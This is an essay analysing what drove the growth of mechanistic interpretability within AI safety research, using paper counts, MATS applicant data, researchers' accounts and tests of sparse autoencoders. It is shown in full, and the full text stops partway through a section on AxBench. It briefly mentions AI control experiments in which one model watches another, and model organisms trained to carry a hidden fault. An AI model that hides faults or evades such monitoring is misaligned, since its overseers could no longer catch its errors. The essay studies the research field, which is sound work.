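Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Three of the best known, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers to their main programmes between 2019 and mid-2026. In one count, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted all of them by title and abstract and classified 2,328 as AI safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

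Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found no safety paper whose abstract named one. They covered ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, adding several on language processing and AI ethics, and found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
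|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards (filters and other defences around a model) | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of idealised agents) | 27 | 37 |
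| AI control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| All safety papers, including smaller topics | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability is the largest category, with 28% of the safety papers in the first count and 35% in the second, but its lead depends on how the categories are defined. Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards all concern attacks and defences. Combining them would make a category larger than interpretability in the first count (783 papers) but smaller in the second (673).

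The two counts are also less independent than they look. They share most of their papers, both rely on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they sort papers into nearly the same four broad classes. Silva and Oduro checked their labels against those of a Google model, Gemma 4. The two sets of labels matched well on which group of topics a paper belonged to, but much less well, after allowing for chance, on whether safety or ethics was a serious aim of the paper. When calculating interpretability's share of safety research, the number of interpretability papers is therefore fairly reliable, but the total number of safety papers is much less certain.

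### Did the share rise or fall?

Silva and Oduro put interpretability together with a few papers on monitoring, and report that this group fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. But there were only 34 safety papers in 2020, against 1,282 in 2025. The percentages therefore correspond to

interpretability and monitoring: 19 papers → about 417 papers

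agent foundations: 6 papers → about 8 papers.

The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, but their share of the field fell by two fifths. Agent foundations shrank to almost none of the field, even though the number of its papers at these conferences did not fall.

In the three-conference count, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. Both counts start from the same 3,669 papers at the shared conferences in 2020, so the difference must come from the extra conferences or from the definitions.

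Silva and Oduro's definitions probably explain most of interpretability's large share of their 2020 count. They count adversarial robustness work as safety research if it concerns language models or agents, but class work on narrow image models as general reliability research. Most robustness work in 2020 was on image classifiers, so this rule excludes what would have been the main competing category. They also count interpretability research that gives general insight into how models work, even if it uses toy models.

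With so few papers, a small change in the rule could erase the decline. If 25 papers on robust image classifiers had counted as safety in 2020, interpretability's share would have been 19 out of 59, or 32%, the same as in 2025, though the looser rule would also admit more papers in 2025 and lower that year's share. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable for this reason. They also compared their labels with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety.

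The trend also depends on the denominator. Interpretability and monitoring rose sevenfold as a share of all papers at the ten conferences, from about 0.3% in 2020 to about 2.1% in 2025, but did not rise as a share of safety papers in the same data. The first share is relevant to a professor who worries that too many machine learning students are taking up interpretability, and the second to a funder who worries about the balance within safety.

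Within safety research, work on attacking and constraining language models gained the most. Robustness, defences, capability control and threat evaluation together rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers. Some of this work is at least as easy to start as steering, since an attack on a chatbot may need only a list of prompts and an account. Almost all safety research now uses evidence that is quick to collect. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, 1.1% included studies of people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. Among ethics papers, the figures were 69%, 10.5% and 4.8%. The suspicion about easy experiments could therefore hold for safety research in general, not just interpretability.

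### Papers that use the name

Mechanistic interpretability is only part of the interpretability category in these counts, and it has grown quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences and found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

The number of papers on the topic rose 3.7-fold in the last year counted. The conferences also grew, from 14,399 papers to 19,800, so the topic's share of all papers rose about 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%. That is still a steep increase, but it measures the use of a name, which may have spread to older kinds of work. Silva and Oduro's wider category has about four times as many papers in 2025, at a partly different set of conferences.

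Other topics grew faster without anyone releasing dictionaries for them. Khanbayov and Kurban list ten fast-growing topics, and mechanistic interpretability comes ninth. Papers on models that handle images as well as text grew 5.6-fold in the same year, those on reasoning 4.6-fold, and those on AI agents 4.3-fold. These figures show that a topic could more than triple in a year for reasons unrelated to interpretability tools, but they don't show what growth was normal, because the list includes only fast-growing topics.

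Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. When they applied their screening method to 2022 data, only 19 of the 71 topics it picked out went on to triple.

### Preprints and blog posts

Conference papers appear months after the work is done and miss much of safety research. Preprints appear sooner and cover more of it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from a database of events and publications, includes keyword searches of the preprint server arXiv. One search covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. Another covers safety research as a whole and counts each paper once.

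| Year | Interpretability search | Safety search | First as a percentage of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The 657 in the last row matches the conference total by coincidence. The percentages are only a rough guide to interpretability's share, because the searches are separate and a paper on probing may not appear in the safety search.

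From 2021 to 2024, interpretability grew more slowly than safety research as a whole. In 2025, the first full year after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, it grew 2.6-fold while the safety search grew 1.7-fold. Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword count also jumps that year. This is the best evidence in these counts that free dictionaries drew people in, but it is weak. Coding agents and new circuit-tracing tools also arrived in 2025, and a yearly total can't separate their effects. Even after the jump, interpretability was a smaller percentage of the safety search than in 2021.

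Cheap experiments are not the only reason topics grow. The same history covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, together with related methods. This training usually takes much more computing than steering does, but preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it became a standard way to build commercial products.

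Grants don't seem to have led the growth in interpretability either, though they may have done so in oncogene research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records only about $1 million in itemised grants for the topic, far less than its number of preprints would suggest. That figure excludes companies' spending on their own research, such as the cost of training Gemma Scope, and $50 million that investors put into the interpretability company Goodfire.

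The Shallow Review, an annual list of technical safety research, includes blog posts as well as papers. Its link counts don't measure the field's growth, because the editors search harder each year. The *Methodology* page gives about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025, but puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. The 2025 edition files each item under a research agenda, which makes it useful for comparing topics within that year.

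About 200 of its roughly 770 agenda entries, or about a quarter, concern the inside of models. Sparse coding, which covers SAEs and their relatives, is the largest of these agendas, with 44 entries. The only larger group overall is a miscellaneous set of red-teaming studies, with 57. Reverse engineering of circuits has 33 entries and steering has 15. AI control has 22, monitoring of models' written reasoning has 17 and agent foundations has 10. Some items appear under more than one agenda.

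Control has 22 entries here for a single year, compared with nine papers in eight years at the three conferences. Researchers who study control mostly publish elsewhere, or their papers end up in another category. So a conference count makes control look more neglected than it is, and probably makes interpretability look somewhat more dominant than it is.

### Who writes the papers

Most of the growth in safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS seems to come from researchers outside AI safety, who may not have given up another safety topic to write them. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did (16%). The search used a fixed list of organisations and missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but including them would raise the 2026 share by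 only a percentage point or two.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Over the same years, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Twice as many specialists could hardly have written 15 times as many papers, so people outside the specialist field must have written a large part of them.

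These totals don't separate interpretability from other topics. Academics may be especially likely to choose it out of scientific curiosity. If so, interpretability could dominate the published papers but take up a much smaller share of the time of people who work on safety for a living. A funder deciding where to send the next specialist needs to know how those people divide their time, which paper counts don't measure.

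### What applicants choose

Applications to training programmes come closer to showing what newcomers want. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors each round. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026 and 126 received offers.

At the last stage, applicants chose "streams", each run by one or more mentors. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups most of the experimental streams by subject. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and the last column shows the share of each area's applicants who were ranked by a mentor in that area.

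| Area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

These three groups overlap. Of the 804 applicants who reached this stage, three quarters applied to at least one interpretability stream, and even more applied to the other two areas. Most were evidently willing to work on several topics, and there is no sign, at least among these applicants, of a large group interested only in interpretability.

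The figures leave out Neel Nanda's stream because he runs his own selection. He is the best-known teacher of mechanistic interpretability, and someone determined to study it might well apply to him first. The table therefore understates demand for interpretability, perhaps by a lot.

Even without him, interpretability had the most applicants per stream of the three areas and the lowest success rate. Chance could explain part of the gap in success rates, which is small and based on 41 people ranked for interpretability and 59 for control and oversight. These figures also measure competition for places, which is different from crowding, because a shortage of mentors could produce the same numbers in a topic that badly needed more researchers.

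MATS decides how many places each topic gets. *MATS mentor selection* describes how it chose mentors for the winter 2024–25 programme of about 80 fellows, using ratings by its advisers and making adjustments afterwards. Fellows' topics therefore reflect the advisers' judgement as well as the applicants' wishes, and MATS could take fewer interpretability mentors if it judged the topic oversupplied.

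MATS also looked at which skills predicted success in each area, using about 325 applicants with complete scores per area. For interpretability, mathematics was by far the strongest predictor, followed by research skill. For control and oversight, the strongest was software engineering, closely followed by soft skills. Cheap tools such as free dictionaries don't teach mathematics, so they may have made a first experiment easy without making it much easier to get a mentor. The difference between the areas also supports Nanda's doubts about how easily people can switch subfields, though the sample contains few successful applicants.

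MATS changed its categories, so its applicant counts don't show whether interest in interpretability rose after the tools appeared. In the winter of 2024–25, interpretability was one of five tracks. By the summer of 2026, it was part of a broad "empirical" track that 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants selected. Some streams also span several research areas. One described in MATS's *Summer 2026* offers projects on AI control, scalable oversight, model organisms and model internals.

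The longer record covers applicants of every kind. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and made offers to 5.7% in summer 2026. Many more people want to work on AI safety than in 2022, which would bring more of them to interpretability even if its appeal had not changed.

### The missing before-and-after comparison

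None of these counts gives the number of SAE papers per quarter or identifies the models studied, so they can't show whether work on a model increased sharply after someone published a dictionary for it.

Two existing datasets could help show whether the topics with the cheapest experiments gained the most papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a scoping review, recorded the type and size of the models in each study, the technique, and whether the code was public. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used Anthropic's models to summarise and tag nearly 4,000 papers. Its database also includes a score for how much computing each paper needed, although the author advises against relying much on these scores. Better scores would make a direct test possible.

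Gemma Scope would make a poor test because Google announced Gemma 2 2B and its dictionaries together, so there is no earlier period in which people studied that model without them. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are more promising because they came out in 2025 and the large release of dictionaries in 2026 covered only some of them. A researcher could count papers on the Qwen3 models with and without dictionaries, before and after the release, while allowing for smaller sets that other groups had published earlier.

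Suppose each group of models attracts 10 papers a quarter before the release. Here are two invented outcomes:

| | Models with dictionaries | Models without | Extra growth with dictionaries | Total papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | – | 20 |
| After, if the tools attract new people | 30 | 18 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 48 |
| After, if existing researchers only switch models | 24 | 12 | 14 − 2 = 12 | 36 |

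In both cases, the number of papers on the models with dictionaries grows by 12 more than the number on the others. But in the second case, nobody joined the field. Each group would have reached 18 papers without the release, and six papers moved from the models without dictionaries to the models with them.

The authors' earlier work would help to tell these outcomes apart. If the extra papers came from people who had already published on interpretability, the dictionaries mostly changed which model those researchers used. If they came from people who had published on scalable oversight or control, interpretability was drawing researchers from other safety topics. First-time authors would be harder to classify, because they have no earlier papers to suggest what they would otherwise have done.

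Papers that use only probes would provide a further check, since a probe doesn't need a dictionary. If the number of these papers rose just as much on the models with dictionaries, those models were probably becoming popular for some other reason.

Even a convincing result wouldn't settle the question of crowding, because a count of publications can't measure what the extra papers achieved or what their authors would have achieved on another topic.

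## Researchers' own accounts and the rival explanations

Several people in the field have said why they think others chose interpretability, which counts of papers and applicants can't show. The LessWrong commenter who mentioned a "tight feedback loop" was replying to a post with a different theory, that interpretability is popular because it helps companies build better AI.

The post compares the field to the American space programme, which at its peak took 4.4% of the federal budget. A friend pointed out to the author that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The author thinks interpretability could likewise show companies where their models are inefficient, and that commercial pressure therefore steers idealistic researchers towards it.

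The commenter doubted this, because nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major difference to what models can do. If anything, its lack of commercial use might have counted against it. The commenter said that interpretability progresses quickly, while most research that might help to align very advanced AI is "utterly soul grinding". The same person often argues that the field is searching under the streetlight, so this wasn't a defence of choosing interpretability.

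Another commenter had talked to a fair number of people who joined the field to work on interpretability. They found it easier to understand than other safety topics, its projects were cleaner, and it seemed less weird to academics. The post's author agreed that these reasons were a large part of the explanation and could easily be convinced that they, together with one Oliver Habryka had raised, were the main ones.

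Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, thinks many young researchers choose mechanistic interpretability because it trains them for ordinary machine learning engineering jobs, which pay extremely well. He also thinks companies like to sponsor junior positions in the field because they know how to judge the work. One commenter was sceptical that Google DeepMind supports Neel Nanda's mentoring to help its general hiring, and Habryka conceded that Nanda has unusual freedom. Another commenter suggested that Habryka might have cause and effect reversed, since people who already like machine learning engineering may choose the kind of safety research that resembles it. At least one researcher's career fits Habryka's account. They spent a summer in the MATS community studying sparse autoencoders on vision models, then joined a video generation team at Meta.

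Open tools fit some of these explanations better than others. They make quick progress easier and probably make projects look cleaner. But they may weaken the career motive, because downloading a dictionary teaches less engineering than training one.

### Enthusiasm and mentoring

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the surge of interest in SAEs in 2023 and 2024 to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. He also mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that Anthropic released briefly. Anthropic had turned up the SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge constantly.

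Anyone could talk to Golden Gate Claude, but outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment without Claude's parameters. If the demo drew people in, it did so because it was striking. Released dictionaries then let them try the same thing on a smaller model.

Nanda has been open about wanting to recruit people. In his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, he said he was partly advertising his list of 200 problems and told the audience, "My main goal with this is to excite people". He also wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. The guide is meant to help beginners "speedrun" their way to possibly doing something useful in two days. They would have little hope of that without a library like TransformerLens, but someone also had to organise the weekend and persuade people to come.

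Arriving early was also a career advantage. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, and that people in a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced researchers extremely quickly. A student who noticed this in 2022 would have had a good reason to choose interpretability over an older field, whatever the experiments cost.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, write that language processing researchers had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, using probes and many of the other methods that are popular now. The people who came to call their work mechanistic mostly arrived from other fields, some from outside machine learning. Arguments that language models could threaten human existence had often drawn them in, and MATS became a key point of entry. Later, the language processing researchers began to use the label too. Saphra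 and Wiegreffe give three reasons: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza", meaning the dinners where student societies at elite universities discuss AI risk.

Grants and forum attention probably helped as well. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that effective altruist charities gave millions of dollars for this work, which is more than itemised records show. LessWrong's page on *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists technical posts that earned up to 118 points from readers.

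### Six months on the bandwagon

At the end of 2024, Daniel Tan described his own entry and exit in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He wrote that he became "incredibly convinced" after hearing about sparse feature circuits, which are diagrams of how SAE features influence one another inside a model. He thought they would finally let people understand language models from end to end. He then "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon".

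At a hackathon, Tan worked on a tool for displaying these circuits. He then joined the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream, where he and Jacob Drori extended the method using transcoders. They saw some signs that it worked, but Tan mainly concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse harmful requests and found almost nothing of interest.

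He decided to leave after six months. He still cared about what a model's goals and beliefs are, but he no longer expected to find out by studying its smallest parts. He complained that researchers couldn't agree on what a feature is, and that too much of the work aimed to validate methods such as SAEs or steering vectors. He also blamed his own poor self-management and mediocre research taste, as well as a shortage of good mentors and collaborators. The biggest problem was motivation, because he didn't enjoy working on the basic methods.

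Tan could hardly have attempted three projects in a few months without cheap tools such as open-weight models and existing SAEs. But how he started and why he left had more to do with people and ideas. Other researchers' results convinced him to start, and a hackathon and a training programme gave him somewhere to do the work. He left for another MATS place, with Owain Evans, whose experiments on how language models reason had impressed him. In September 2026 Tan was still working on AI safety, and his recent posts were about training models to be honest and well aligned.

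Tan's case doesn't fit Wentworth's account of how easy topics keep people. Like Wentworth's Bob, he had small, tangible results, but he left anyway, at a time when he thought public optimism about interpretability was higher than ever. Cheap experiments may have helped him leave by letting him find out in six months that the work didn't suit him. If many newcomers do the same, easy entry will raise the number of people trying a topic at any moment, but few of them will stay long.

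### How far to trust these accounts

These accounts come from a handful of people, several of whom know or have worked with one another. They speak mostly about other people's motives, which they can only guess at. Even Tan's description of his own motives is partly hindsight. He calls SAEs a bandwagon now that he has stopped working on them, but when he started he believed they would work.

Most of the speakers also have a stake in the answer. Garriga-Alonso thinks SAEs are still promising and that their critics have overcorrected. If charisma inflated the bubble, its bursting is weaker evidence against the method, which helps his case. He also says that he didn't follow the excitement at its peak and that SAEs never helped his own research, so he has less to defend than most. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, some of whose members complained publicly that the newcomers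 were reinventing their methods. The LessWrong post urges people to reconsider working on interpretability at all.

Statements that embarrass the speaker deserve more weight. Charbel-Raphaël admits that he redirected too many students to interpretability, and reconstructs his reasoning as "I have a math/ML background, how can I recycle that?" Nanda said in September 2025 that the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental SAE research, and included some of his own papers in it. Joseph Bloom helped to rebuild Neuronpedia around SAEs, so he has less reason than most to criticise the people who use such tools. But he thinks many people now working in the more legible areas haven't understood the alignment problem well enough to see where the field might be choosing problems because they are easy to study.

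### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions, which is more useful than asking which speaker sounds most convincing.

| Main reason people come | When they come | Models they study | Who they are | What they do later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, quick experiments | After a tool's release | Those the tools support | People with little money or computing | Move when another topic becomes as easy |
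| Skills for well-paid jobs | When companies are hiring | Recent ones that employers use | People who want to be engineers | Leave for industry |
| Academic respectability | Once conferences accept the topic | Any that reviewers accept | Students and academics | Stay while they can publish |
| Usefulness to AI companies | When companies expect a benefit | Large commercial ones | Company staff and those they fund | Stay if it improves products |
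| Enthusiastic mentors | When a mentor starts recruiting | Those used in teaching | The mentor's students and audience | Follow the mentor elsewhere |
| Belief that the method will work | After a striking result | Those that could test the result | People worried about AI risk | Leave after disappointing tests |

The timing counts against released dictionaries as the original cause, because interpretability was already popular the year before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024. Students finishing the ARENA course in June 2023 did 14 of their 16 projects on interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël reported this that August, and also found that interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as Apart Research's other hackathons and that interpretability was among the most competitive subjects at MATS.

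TransformerLens did exist by then, so the library could still have been responsible. But Nanda wrote both the library and the problem list, and he was the field's best-known mentor. A student who started in early 2023 could get the software, the project and the encouragement from him, so it is nearly impossible to tell which of the three mattered. The ARENA figure has a similar problem, because students who have just spent weeks on interpretability exercises naturally think of interpretability projects.

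For SAEs, a striking result came before the free tools. Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, published SAE papers in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the "flurry" of follow-up work that Anthropic's results inspired. They list Gemma Scope, the largest free set of dictionaries, as part of that work, so it may have prolonged or widened the surge but could not have started it. The jump in interpretability preprints in 2025 is consistent with a longer or wider surge.

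Academic respectability can't explain the early arrivals either. Until mid-2023, most people who called their work mechanistic shared it on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and rarely in academic venues. Respectability much better explains the later arrival of established language researchers.

The cheap-tools explanation best predicts which models people study. Most of the recent papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked used only weak models, and researchers still study GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. A wish to impress employers or improve commercial products would lead few people to such models, though mentors might, since tutorials often use small models. The tools also seem to influence what people do with a model. Anthropic released a circuit-tracing library in 2025, and its developers observed that plenty of research used SAEs and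 transcoders but little assembled their features into circuits, for which fewer libraries existed. Free SAEs also make it easy to start a project whose only motivation is "what if we used SAEs for X?", which Nanda warned newcomers against in the same year.

Each explanation fits some of the people who enter the field. The developer of *Striatica*, a tool that displays the features of GPT-2 Small in three dimensions, is an independent researcher from information security and video production. They would have struggled to train a full set of dictionaries, so their work is a good example of what low costs allow. Charbel-Raphaël had mathematical skills to reuse, and many of the newcomers Saphra and Wiegreffe describe were worried about human extinction. Low costs and worry about extinction are compatible explanations, because a worried person without a laboratory needs research they can afford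 to do.

The best evidence against cost as the main driver is that opinion seems to have turned against SAEs even as they became steadily easier to use through 2025. Garriga-Alonso says people began telling him that SAEs didn't work and implying that he should do something else. He places the turning point at Google DeepMind's announcement that it was disappointed with SAEs and was moving to probes. If low costs had been the main attraction, better tools should have kept people interested. Opinion instead seems to have followed test results and the judgement of a respected team, as the explanations based on mentors and belief in the method both predict. However, Garriga-Alonso is reporting conversations, and preprints jumped that year, so what people said about SAEs may have changed well before what they worked on.

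Some groups kept working on SAEs. In October 2025 Anthropic reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had used them to find features shared by text and drawings in its own models, up to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trains its own dictionaries, so free downloads don't explain this work. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mentioned both the excitement about SAEs and the growing number of negative results, and took the doubts as a reason to test SAEs further. A declining method can thus keep producing papers for some time, partly because researchers test whether the doubts about it are justified. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly predicted in 2024 that if safety researchers lost faith in interpretability as a whole, many would leave and some of the funding would go, but others would stay out of curiosity.

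Of the rival explanations, usefulness to AI companies has the least support. It might explain why companies employ interpretability teams, but not why students with no connection to those companies spend weekends studying GPT-2 Small. Even within companies, one commenter guessed that direct commercial benefit accounts for less than half the funding of safety staff who focus on the risk of an AI takeover.

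### Cheap topics that stayed small

Low cost is not enough to fill a topic, since some cheap topics attract little work. Agent foundations, for example, needs little more than paper and time, yet it remains a tiny topic at the main machine learning conferences. This suggests that the cost of an experiment matters less than whether the work soon produces a result, which agent foundations rarely does.

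AI control and model organisms are harder to explain, because both had even fewer papers at the same conferences although their experiments can give results within days. Many control experiments need only a set of tasks and paid access to two models, one to do the work and one to watch it. To make a model organism, a researcher can use a single graphics card to train a small open-weight model to have a hidden fault.

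Conference counts understate interest in control, which was about as popular as interpretability among MATS applicants. Control also got its name more recently, so it has had less time to develop courses, libraries and a tradition of conference papers. Interpretability had most of these by 2023, as well as an older academic community ready to adopt its name. Low costs probably attract the most researchers when a topic already has teachers and an audience, and may attract few without them.

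Model organisms could provide a test. Researchers have begun to release ready-made ones, so a beginner no longer has to train a faulty model before studying it. If researchers choose topics for ease of experimentation, papers should soon concentrate on the models that people can download. But Nanda has already recommended model organisms as a first project, so it would again be hard to separate the effect of an easy tool from that of his encouragement.

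## What the popular methods achieved when tested

In 2025 many researchers lost confidence in SAEs after a series of experiments comparing them with simpler methods. Until then, people who designed SAEs had mostly compared them with one another, using a score that is quick to compute and easy to improve.

### The score that guided SAE design

A good dictionary should rebuild activations accurately while using only a few features at a time. To measure sparsity, researchers count how many features are active on an average token. To measure accuracy, they often put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it becomes at predicting the next word:

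loss recovered = (error with zeros − error with rebuilt activations) / (error with zeros − normal error).

Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.5, rises to 10.5 when zeros replace the activations, and is 2.9 when the SAE's reconstructions replace them. The SAE has recovered 7.6 of the 8 points that zeroing added, or 95%. Designers train several SAEs, plot their accuracy against the number of active features, and claim an improvement if the new curve lies above the old one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) say in *SAEBench* that this comparison dominated the development of SAEs, while results on interpretability were often secondary or inconclusive.

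The comparison can favour the worse dictionary. Suppose one dictionary has separate features for mammals and pigs, so a sentence about pigs activates both. A second dictionary has one feature for everything about pigs, including that they are mammals, and another for "mammals except pigs". The second dictionary scores better because it rebuilds the same activations with one active feature instead of two, but anyone who uses its mammal feature to look for mammals will miss every pig. Karvonen and colleagues describe real cases of this problem, which researchers call feature absorption. A feature for words starting with S might work on 95% of them and fail on the rest for no apparent reason. An infinitely large dictionary could even rebuild everything perfectly with one feature per activation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

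Korznikov and colleagues tested the explained variance score on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They built each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions appearing far more often than others. Four SAE designs all scored 0.71, meaning that they captured 71% of the variation in the activations, even though one design had found 43% of the true directions and the other three had found only 7% to 9%.

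The methods found almost only common features. This matters for safety because a feature for something like deceiving a user might be rare in ordinary text. In a simpler test where every feature was equally common, the best design found 99.9% of them. Real activations may have more structure than the sums of random directions used in these tests, so recovery rates for real dictionaries could be quite different.

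### Better tests that were harder to read

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to score SAEs on eight measures instead of one. These include whether a single feature can identify a known concept and whether one fact a model has learned can be changed without affecting related facts. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific concepts at several levels, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity.

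The team found a similar problem when it increased dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000. The larger dictionaries rebuilt activations better and their features were easier to label, but absorption got worse in every design (only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs). Anyone who chose a dictionary by its reconstruction would have picked the larger one without noticing the increase in absorption.

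David Chanin, who had helped to write SAEBench, later checked its measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) concludes that researchers should stop using two of them, both of which test whether removing a few features removes one concept cleanly. At one setting, the scores on both fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. Matryoshka SAEs had outperformed other designs on five measures, including these two, so the case for that design is weaker than it looked.

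When one of the two measures was run repeatedly on a single dictionary, the average score was 0.094, and scores varied so much between runs that two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 before a single comparison meant much. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the variants, and four of those seven were the old reconstruction measures. Many of the newer tests were too noisy to guide small improvements, although they were closer to what people wanted to know than the old score, which was precise but measured something of doubtful value.

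Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs. The company later wrote that in the first six months the team learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. The team found designs that reduced the reconstruction error, but didn't know how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would make possible.

### Readable features in a model that had learned nothing

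Researchers also judged dictionaries by whether their features made sense. In the automated version of this test, a language model labels a feature, then uses the label to predict where else the feature will be active. The feature gets a high score if the predictions are accurate.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on models with random parameters. They used Pythia, a family of open-weight models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on several copies with scrambled parameters, then sampled 100 features per SAE. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the normal and scrambled versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the normal model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and its scores dropped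 to about the level of guessing.

A scrambled model contains no knowledge of deception or French cooking, but the same word still tends to produce similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday", and a language model can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from the scrambled models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features at later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

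So the trained features did differ, and a fairly simple measure could detect it. Garriga-Alonso thinks the experiment mostly shows that automated labelling is still bad, and expects it to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. Heap and colleagues seem to have moved some way towards this view. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then retitled it to blame the metrics. Either way, a newcomer who finds hundreds of sensible labels in a dictionary has weak evidence that the dictionary explains how the model works.

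In a related check on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while forcing parts of them to stay random or close to random. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on how easy their features were to label (0.87 against 0.90), identifying concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

This result is less damning than it sounds because one of the restrictions, that each direction keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, is loose. A direction of length one can meet it and still have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a component of 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. The stricter versions, which fix directions or activation patterns at random, better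 test whether learning matters.

### SAEs against simple baselines

None of these experiments shows whether SAEs are more useful than other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025 by a mostly Stanford team, tested that directly. It compared about a dozen ways of detecting a concept in a text and of making a model write about it, using two Gemma 2 models, the Gemma Scope dictionaries and 500 concepts for each layer studied. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for those dictionaries, so an SAE feature supposedly represented every concept.

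For each concept, a language model wrote 72 examples that contained it, and the team paired them with 72 that did not. Methods that learn from examples could use all 144. The examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept.

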